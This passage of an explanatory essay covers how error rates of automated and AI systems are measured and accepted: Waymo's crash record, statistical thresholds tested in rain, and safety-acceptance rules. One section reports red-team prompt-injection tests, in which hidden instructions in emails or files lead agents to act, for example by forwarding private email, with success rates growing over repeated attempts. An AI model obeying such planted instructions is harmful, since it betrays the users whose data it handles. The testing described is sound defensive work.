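But very dense fog might make all three sensors fail together, as darkness did with the factory's two devices. If that happens in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails at least nine times as often as the estimate, and the 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues call the version that assumes independence a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

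The framework defines risk in terms of probability, which is one side of the dispute over definitions. According to the framework, analysts often define risk as expected harm, and the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is helpful but not crucial, because analysts can express both as probabilities and carry them through to the result.

### The driverless record in 2026

When RAND published its study, 275 million driverless miles seemed far away. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its rates of crashes, whoever was at fault, next to those of human drivers in the same cities:

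| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The record is long enough to support claims about the first two rates. It includes about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. For serious injuries, the published figures imply three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human figure.

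Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. With so few serious crashes, a handful of unknown cases could change the rate noticeably, though it would take dozens to raise it to the human rate. But the company doesn't adjust the human figure for serious crashes that nobody reported, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

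Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Having nobody inside to get hurt probably explains only part of the lower injury rate, because the injury figures include people outside the car. Airbags also open whether or not anyone is on board, and the rate of crashes in which an airbag opens is 82% lower, the same reduction as for injuries.

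Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked Waymo's record independently in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but the sample was small.

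This check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplies the mileage. Other companies with highly automated cars publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The record can't yet show that the cars kill fewer people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three or four in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in none, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the lower end of the human range. With one fatal crash, the upper bound would be about 1.7, above that range.

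Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It may have enough soon, because its cars drive millions of miles a week and a record with one death would need about 435 million miles to rule out the human rate that RAND used. Companies reported no fatal crashes for the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but Waymo's cars drove only 50 million driverless miles in that period, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Having no fatal crashes over that distance rules out only rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate.

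The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record is worth for a new one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor started 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. The new version must then drive this far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

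| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. In the least favorable case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. The old version's clean record is no evidence against this. An assessor could instead use only evidence about the new version, but would then need a good reason to be 90% confident in it before it had driven anywhere.

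Waymo uses its Safety Framework to decide whether to release new software before that software has a road record. It then uses crash data to check whether this process works. The low injury rates are good evidence that it has worked so far. How far they apply to the latest release depends on how much Waymo changed and whether its pre-release tests would have detected a decline in safety.

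## What is a measured rate worth when conditions change or someone seeks out the errors?

A measured rate applies only to the population of situations it was measured on. Waymo's record comes from cities that get little snow, so it doesn't show how often the cars would crash in a snowstorm. The detector on the factory's driverless trucks misses 0.1% of people in the staged encounters and 2% in the packing hall, and both figures are correct because they describe different populations. Statistical methods can guarantee that an error rate stays within a limit, even for a model that nobody understands, but each guarantee also applies to only one population.

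### What a statistical guarantee covers

Suppose the trucks keep braking for shadows, and the engineers want at most 5% of the detections that trigger the brakes to be wrong. They calculate how uncertain the detector is about each detection, and the trucks ignore any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. A stricter threshold makes the trucks ignore more shadows but also more people, so the engineers want the loosest one that still meets the 5% limit.

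A method called Learn then Test finds such a threshold in four steps:

1. The engineers collect calibration data, which are recordings that played no part in the training, and mark each detection as right or wrong.
2. They fix a list of possible thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. Starting with the strictest, they test each threshold on the calibration data. It passes if results this good would have a probability of at most 5% when the true share of wrong detections is above the limit.
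4. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed.

The engineers then have at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit. They test the thresholds in order and stop at the first failure, so they can choose a bad one only if the first bad threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. A related method, conformal risk control, keeps the expected error rate below a limit instead of giving a probability that the limit holds.

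*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) explains that these guarantees hold only if the cases in use have the same distribution as the calibration data. Even then, they hold only on average over that distribution. Suppose 90% of the factory's recordings come from lit aisles, where 3% of the accepted detections are wrong, and 10% come from dark aisles, where 20% are wrong. The average is 4.7%, which meets the limit. If a new night shift raises the share of dark recordings to 30%, the average rises to 8.1%, although the detector and the threshold are the same.

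Engineers can partly correct for a change in conditions. If only the mix of inputs has changed and they know how it changed, they can reweight the calibration data. They can also set a separate threshold for each condition, but they may have too few recordings of the rare conditions. A threshold that meets the limit in both lit and dark aisles meets it for any mix of the two, as long as the dark aisles in use resemble those in the recordings.

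### Taking a threshold into rain

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to evaluate how a driving system responds to conditions, possibly including rain, that can trigger dangerous behavior. But the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't cover others. Patel and Jung, of Kempten University of Applied Sciences, therefore tested what happens when engineers choose a threshold in one condition and use it unchanged in another.

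Patel and Jung trained lidar detectors to find cars in two public sets of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. Each detector combines four separately trained neural networks. One measure of uncertainty increases when the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, and the other increases when their confidence that a car is there falls. The limit applies to the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame (a single lidar snapshot), averaged over all frames. They fixed three target limits in advance, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two looser ones, 5% and 10%, for exploration.

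Their test calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rate in the new condition and compares it with the limit. There are three possible verdicts. If the factory tested its detector on the night shift in this way, with its limit of 0.2% for missed people, the results might look like this:

| Night-shift test | Measured miss rate | 95% confidence interval | Is the limit met at night? |
|---|---|---|---|
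| 20 misses in 20,000 encounters | 0.10% | 0.06% to 0.15% | Yes ("applicable") |
| 3 misses in 2,000 encounters | 0.15% | 0.03% to 0.44% | Unknown ("not determined") |
| 20 misses in 2,000 encounters | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% | No ("not applicable") |

In the second row, the measured rate is within the limit, but the test is so small that the true rate could be more than twice the limit.

Patel and Jung compared near cars with far cars, clear weather with rain, and one dataset and its detector with the other. The results depended on what they counted as one independent test. Consecutive labeled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position, so a hundred frames from one recording amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Counting each recording as one test avoids most of this problem. A recording is a scene of about 20 seconds in nuScenes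 and a drive in KITTI.

When Patel and Jung counted recordings, only 5 of 240 tests gave a definite verdict, and all five verdicts were "applicable" at the loosest limit, 10%. By the zero-failure bound, a 1% limit requires at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The two datasets had only 150 and 45 recordings for this. Each step had no more than 12 rain recordings, and even 12 without a wrong detection would be consistent with a rate of up to about 26%.

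Counting frames gave 168 definite verdicts but overstates the evidence. Patel and Jung randomly divided the frames in five ways and repeated the tests for each. At the 1% limit, one threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Some changes of distance also broke this limit in one or three divisions, but rain never did. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain failed in at least four divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty measures. Thresholds moved in the opposite direction met the limit every time.

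Some thresholds met the 1% limit only by rejecting most of the correct detections too. The transferred thresholds that met this limit each kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame in which the software rejects every detection counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold can meet the limit by withholding almost every car detection from the steering software. Even thresholds chosen in the same condition typically kept no more than 33%, so the change of condition was not the main reason for the losses. Patel and Jung recommend a second limit for missed objects, which can be more dangerous than false detections.

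### Why the thresholds failed

A threshold can fail in a new condition even if the uncertainty measure works as well as before. On KITTI, 34% of all detections of near cars were wrong, compared with 76% for far cars. Suppose a threshold lets through 10% of the wrong detections and 80% of the correct ones at both distances:

| Per 1,000 detections | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections | 340 | 760 |
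| Correct detections | 660 | 240 |
| Wrong detections accepted | 34 | 76 |
| Correct detections accepted | 528 | 192 |
| Share of accepted detections that are wrong | 6% | 28% |

In the actual data, the uncertainty measures also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong detections when cars were far away, but not when it rained. Engineers often summarize this ability with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For one measure, the area rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. But more of the detections were wrong, and they were spread differently over the frames. With a threshold that Patel and Jung had chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, which an engineer who monitored only the area under the curve would not have noticed.

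These figures apply only to the detectors in the study. The nuScenes detector had only about half the usual training and found 40% of the labeled cars. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole difference. The study gives better evidence about how much data such a claim needs than about how dangerous rain is. If the verdict is "not determined", Patel and Jung advise developers to treat the condition as unverified and record more data. If it is "not applicable", the developers can choose a new threshold or keep the vehicle out of that condition, which would narrow its validity envelope.

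### One right answer or sixteen

Even when conditions stay the same, an error rate for single answers doesn't show how consistent a system is. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, measured consistency directly for 18 AI models. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question repeatedly.

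| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| The right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries | 100% |
| Success every time, across repeated tries and all variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of cases. The best models did much better, which suggests that their errors cluster in certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The models' consistency therefore falls between the single-try rate and the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

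Which of these figures matters depends on how the model is used. A designer who can see that an answer is wrong and ask again needs only one success in several tries, but a company whose software sends the model's answers straight to customers needs the model to be right every time.

The figures don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. These choices make the test good at finding inconsistency, but they also make errors more common than they would be in a random sample of easy questions. Other people look for errors to exploit them rather than to measure them.

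### Does an attack have a probability?

Suppose a worker learns that the factory's detector misses people who crouch beside a pallet, and crouches there to stage an accident and claim compensation. The measured miss rate of 0.1% doesn't apply to this worker, because it describes encounters with people who aren't trying to avoid detection.

The factory also can't measure how likely someone is to try this. Aven's objection to frequencies for terrorist attacks applies here too. A long-run frequency, or "chance", requires a series of situations so similar that their order doesn't matter. Without such a series, a chance of an attack "has no meaning", although an analyst can still give a knowledge-based probability.

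The order of attacks usually matters because one attack changes the conditions for the next, whereas throws of a die don't affect each other. After a staged accident, the factory would install cameras or retrain the detector, and the next person with the same idea would have heard about the first attempt.

One objection is that some attacks are common enough to count. A bank that sees thousands of attempted card frauds a month can calculate what share succeeds, and that share may be a good forecast for the next month. This is consistent with Aven's argument if the situations are stable enough to treat as one population. But criminals who find a new method can change the share suddenly, so the bank has less reason to trust a long record than an engineer who studies metal fatigue has.

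If the factory's safety manager estimates a 5% probability that somebody will stage an accident this year, the estimate is based on what the manager knows about the workers, their grievances and the compensation rules. More tests of the detector won't improve that estimate. But testers can measure how often a specified kind of attempt succeeds against a given system, because they can repeat the attempt under the same conditions as often as they like.

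### A hundred attempts

An attacker can also repeat attempts, and usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1%, the results are:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A system that resists 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who makes 100. An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed. If the probability of success rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 2% on the hundredth, the attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

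The result can also be much lower. Suppose that an attack always works on one system in a hundred and never works on the others. A single attempt on a randomly chosen system then has a 1% chance of success, and 100 identical attempts on that system have the same 1% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate of 1% for single attempts is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to almost 100% after 100 attempts. Testers have to make repeated attempts to find out where in that range the rate lies.

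### Measured success rates for prompt injection

AI developers run such tests for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will read and follow it. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files, so one that handles private email might follow the instruction and forward that email to a stranger.

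Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports several tests. In one, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions in 37 scenarios. It selected attacks that worked on many different models. The figures show how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
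| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

Even on a standard test, the rate depends on which attacks the test includes. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September document, the rate was 4.8%, and the results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The safeguards during the test had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

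These attacks were fixed in advance. For other tests, Gray Swan has built an attacking program that improves with practice. It trained the program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it on the newer models in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for models using extended reasoning, without an additional safeguard that checks incoming content for hidden instructions:

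| Model | First attacker: successful attempts | First attacker: scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 57% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 91% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19% | 36 of 40 |

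The ranking of the models depends on the attacker. Claude Opus 5 was more robust than Claude Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but less robust against the stronger one. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 were also concentrated in certain scenarios. The first attacker never succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, although 200 attempts would almost always include a success if each attempt had a 2.7% probability of success in every scenario.

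The rates for Claude Fable 5.1 describe a whole system as well as a model. A filter passes requests that may involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, meant to prevent a different kind of harm, had apparently made the system more vulnerable to these attacks. The additional check for hidden instructions reduced the system's rate from 57% to 13%.

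A rate of zero can also depend on the attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. When the model used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards, an earlier attacking program had never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. A stronger program succeeded against the same model on 17.8% of single attempts, and with 200 attempts it succeeded at least once for 78.6% of the attacker's goals. In coding tests, attacks on this model still had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts.

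In the September browser tests, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with all safeguards on. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,100 in total, but attempts at the same scenario are related. If only the scenarios count as independent, the result rules out a success rate above about 2.7% of scenarios. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had developed against an older model.

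In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates grew with the number of attempts. It also found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of task and that Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Comparing systems under the same attack

These percentages arguably describe no real population. In the coding tests, the attacker was a program that practiced on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. According to the February document, success rates will probably be lower in real use. But a real attacker may be more skilled than the program, or may find a method it never tried.

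A rate with a stated attacker and number of attempts is still useful for comparing systems. If two systems face the same attacking program in the same scenarios, the difference between their rates reflects the systems. The drop from 57% to 13%, for example, is good evidence that checking incoming content helps, even if neither figure will occur in real use. A high rate also proves that a weakness exists, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety because the attacker may have been poor.

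The change in ranking shows that even a comparison between systems is reliable only for the attackers in the test, so a buyer should look for results from several attackers. The attacks should also not be tailored to one of the systems. Models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on attacks from those competitions, and Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison.

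To estimate the risk of an actual attack, a company has to combine a measured rate with a degree of belief. Suppose it gives a 20% probability that somebody will attack its coding agent this year, and the agent uses Claude Fable 5.1 without the additional check. In Gray Swan's test with fixed attacks, 15 attempts succeeded in 0.3% of coding cases. The stronger program succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios, or 95%. If the company applies these rates to its own agent, the probability of a successful attack is one of these:

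With fixed attacks and 15 attempts: 0.20 × 0.003 = 0.06%

With the stronger program and 200 attempts: 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%

The second figure is more than 300 times the first, although the model and the 20% are the same. A useful risk description would therefore state the assumed attacker and number of attempts next to the result, as part of the background knowledge.

The company can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, blocking an attacker after ten failures reduces the chance of at least one success from 63% over 100 attempts to less than 10%. This works only if the company notices the failures. An attacker who can access the same model elsewhere may practice there first.

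## By what rule is a remaining error rate accepted?

A company that knows how often its system fails, and under what conditions, still has to decide whether the system is good enough. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option. The acceptance rules engineers use also rely on comparisons, but they compare different things, so the same system can pass one rule and fail another.

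### Four rules for one fleet of trucks

Four rules are common in safety engineering:

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**, a principle from British regulation, requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is out of proportion to the benefit.
- **GAMAB**, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
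- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** limits how much a technical system may add to a person's risk of death. The benchmark is the death rate from illness and other internal causes in the age group where that rate is lowest. European railway engineers traditionally put it at 2 in 10,000 a year and let one system add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000.
- **Positive risk balance** requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers.

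In the earlier factory example, human drivers injure four workers a year, the new driverless trucks would injure one, and a cheap bumper would prevent half of the injuries caused by the new trucks. Suppose also that the factory has 500 workers, one injury in 250 is fatal, and an older type of driverless truck, which follows a fixed route, would injure one worker every two years.

| Rule | Comparison | Are the new trucks acceptable? |
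|---|---|---|
| ALARP | The cost of the bumper with the injuries it would prevent | Not without the bumper |
| GAMAB | 1 injury a year with 0.5 for the older trucks | No |
| MEM | 0.8 deaths per 100,000 workers a year with a limit of 1 | Yes |
| Positive risk balance | 1 injury a year with 4 for human drivers | Yes |

With the bumper, the new trucks would also injure one worker every two years, so they would pass all four rules unless somebody found another cheap improvement.

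Each rule also has a weakness when used alone. The best detector a factory can reasonably afford may still be dangerous, so ALARP needs an upper limit on the risk. GAMAB needs an existing system to compare against, and often there is none, because many companies use machine learning for tasks that no earlier machine could do. The other two rules give an operator who has met them no reason to reduce the risk further.

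### From a benchmark to a test distance

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on dangers that driving systems pose when no part has broken, lets manufacturers choose among these rules or use another. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace how the standard turns the chosen rule into a test. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes for no reason.

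The manufacturer first chooses a benchmark, which in the standard's example is the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Traffic statistics then give the acceptance criterion, the highest acceptable rate of harm. With invented numbers, if a country's vehicles drive 600 billion kilometers a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, the rate is one per 2 million kilometers. In that example, unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than this.

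The last step is to convert the criterion A into a validation target, meaning a result that the car must achieve in a test. If α is the accepted chance that a car that breaks the limit will pass by luck, the car must drive this far without braking unnecessarily:

distance = −ln(α) / A

For α = 5%, the zero-failure bound is about 3/A, or 6 million kilometers. If the car brakes unnecessarily even once over that distance, it fails the test. The manufacturer can't then simply extend the test, because that would give a bad system more chances to pass.

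This target is very strict because it treats every unnecessary braking as a collision. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in only 10% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in time in 20% of those. The acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is then

A / (0.10 × 0.20) = one per 40,000 kilometers

and the test distance falls to 120,000 kilometers. Betschinske and colleagues consider this a sound way to reduce testing if the manufacturer checks the assumptions. They warn that the calculation ignores how uncertain the two percentages are, and that the percentages may depend on the system itself.

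The benchmark also contains an error in the other direction, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevents 40% of them, but unnecessary braking causes as many collisions as human drivers used to, the total number of collisions rises by 60%. The original target was so strict that this problem didn't show. A manufacturer that relaxes the target should also correct the benchmark by allowing unnecessary braking to cause at most 40% as many collisions as human drivers do. The acceptable rate is then one per 100,000 kilometers, and the test distance is 300,000 kilometers.

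A manufacturer might also overlook a system that needs such a criterion. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible, the function received the lowest rating under the industry's standard for malfunctions, and that rating brings no special safety requirements. But the perception software could classify an unsuitable road as suitable, and someone could be severely injured. The researchers conclude that ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk despite the low rating.

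### A numerical target joined to ALARP

A numerical limit and ALARP have different weaknesses, so a developer can require both. In 2021, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE proposed organizing the safety case for an AI component this way. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Theirs has two branches, which developers use to show that the component meets a numerical target and that they have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

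The ALARP branch matters most when the target is easy to meet. For example, a new warning system for machine operators might be useful even if it often fails to warn, because operators previously had no warning. The target could then be so lenient that developers would meet it without fixing faults they could easily fix.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, apply a numerical limit to software that recognizes stop signs in Germany. The software may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the rest of the car that it is unsure. The developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit, so in a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149, even though 0.2% would be 200.

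The car might also leave the conditions covered by the test, for instance by crossing into France. Kläs and colleagues assume that this happens in 0.05% of cases and, as a worst case, that the software fails in all of them. The limit for German stop signs then falls to about 0.15%, and the number of misses permitted in the test falls to roughly 105. If 0.2% of cases fell outside the tested conditions, those cases alone would use up the whole allowance, and even a perfect test result would not be enough.

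The 0.05% in this calculation comes partly from records of where cars have driven and partly from expert judgment, so the acceptance rule depends on background knowledge. A small error in that figure can matter as much as dozens of misses in the test.

### What a wrong answer costs

ALARP requires some way to judge whether another improvement is worth its cost. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose to calculate this. (Three of the five work for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.) They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's incorrect or misused outputs. For a case whose true state is s, it is

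R(s) = sum over all outputs o of Pr(o | s) × cost of acting on o when the truth is s

In their example, a model examines X-ray images of welds for three defects: cracks, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal), and lack of penetration, where the weld doesn't reach the full depth of the joint. An inspector charges £350 per image and is assumed, for simplicity, never to make a mistake. A company can use the inspector, the model alone, or a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images that the model labels as cracks or lack of penetration.

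The model got 15 of 246 test images wrong, an error rate of 6.1%. The expected costs per weld, including repairs and failures, are as follows:

| True state | Test images | Defects the model labeled as sound | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | 77 | – | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracks | 64 | 2 | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
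| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The model saves money on sound welds and loses it on defective ones. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper than the inspector only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. It saves about £208 per weld in a project where 95% of welds are sound, but costs about £286 more per weld in one where 70% are. A company that followed this method would use the hybrid only in the first project, even though the model's chance of error for each type of weld is the same in both.

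In the row for lack of penetration, the model recognized all 60 cases, yet relying on it costs over £1,000 more per weld than using the inspector. This is because Di Francesco and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which here adds one imaginary case of each of the model's four possible answers. The probability that the model classifies such a weld as sound is therefore 1/64, or about 1.6%. The calculation treats every missed defect as a failure, which costs an average of £97,500 for this type, so an error that never occurred in the test adds about £1,520 to the expected cost.

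Another assessor might give each imaginary case a tenth of the weight. The £1,520 would then fall to about £160, and the model alone would cost about £3,160 per weld, less than the inspector. Testing 540 more such welds without an error, nine times as many as in the original test, would have exactly the same effect. Few managers would notice this choice of prior.

The company can also calculate the most that further testing could be worth, which is £5,107 for 100 welds with lack of penetration. If the tests would cost more than that, the researchers would stop testing and consider the model risk ALARP. For sound welds, more testing is worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision.

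This method shows when more knowledge is worth paying for, but it is open to two objections. It lets operators stop reducing a risk once the cost equals the benefit. British practice traditionally requires them to continue unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, so stopping at equality is too early when lives are at stake. The method also requires a price for every failure. The figures here are illustrative, but a company that set its failure costs too low could justify almost any error rate.

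### Careful and competent drivers

Laws on automated driving mostly use human drivers as the benchmark. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) examines several of them. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, while EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both require such systems to be free of unreasonable risk. They define unreasonable risk as risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but neither defines risk itself.

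A manufacturer therefore knows what to compare its vehicle with, but not exactly what to measure. It could count deaths, injuries or all crashes, and express them per kilometer, per hour or per trip. Nolte and colleagues add that the UN regulation doesn't tie the comparison to the conditions the system is designed for. The benchmark is also hard to measure. Accident statistics include drunk and tired drivers, so someone has to estimate how many crashes careful drivers would have had.

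*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. A footnote in its second annex gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is one death in about 300 million miles, roughly a third of the US rate for human drivers that RAND used.

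A manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate that rate under the zero-failure bound. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles have limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need more than two years to accumulate those hours. A manufacturer therefore can't show that a vehicle meets this criterion through test driving alone before it goes on sale, and has to rely on simulations and arguments about parts of the system.

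*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the second annex unchanged. It allows for unlimited numbers of vehicles that park themselves at up to 30 kilometers per hour, but they must avoid *all* collisions with people or obstacles in their path. An absolute requirement is easier to justify at parking speed, because a vehicle can then stop almost at once, but no number of tests can show that the collision rate is exactly zero. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum also adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which UNECE (2026) lists as number 185.

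The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles that hold automated vehicles to a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". It doesn't define risk or safety, but Nolte and colleagues find it the most consistent of the laws they examined because it clearly accepts that some risk will remain. German rules are less clear. One passage allows no significant danger beyond the general risk of local traffic, while another requires authorities to withdraw a permit if they can't rule out hazards to life and limb, which would ban every vehicle if read literally.

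### Who judges under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act covers many other kinds of AI system, and Article 9 requires providers of those classified as high-risk to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical limit and no benchmark like the careful driver, so a provider could in principle use any of the four rules to argue that its system's residual risk is acceptable.

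Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that the Act leaves technical details to standards. They also object that the Act doesn't explain why a system that meets all its requirements would be safe, and they recommend safety cases to fill this gap.

These requirements don't apply yet. The EU published an amending regulation on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those that are part of a product or serve as its safety component.

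The factory's trucks will probably be regulated through the machinery rules rather than directly under the Act. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendment exempts products under the Machinery Regulation from direct application of the Act. The European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Until it does, a manufacturer of such trucks can't know whether the residual-risk test will keep its current wording.

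### When a lower total is not enough

Most of these comparisons use a total or an average. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a lower total of harm does not make a vehicle acceptably safe. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrian deaths. With invented numbers for a large country, the result could look like this:

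| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths per year | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Other road deaths per year | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

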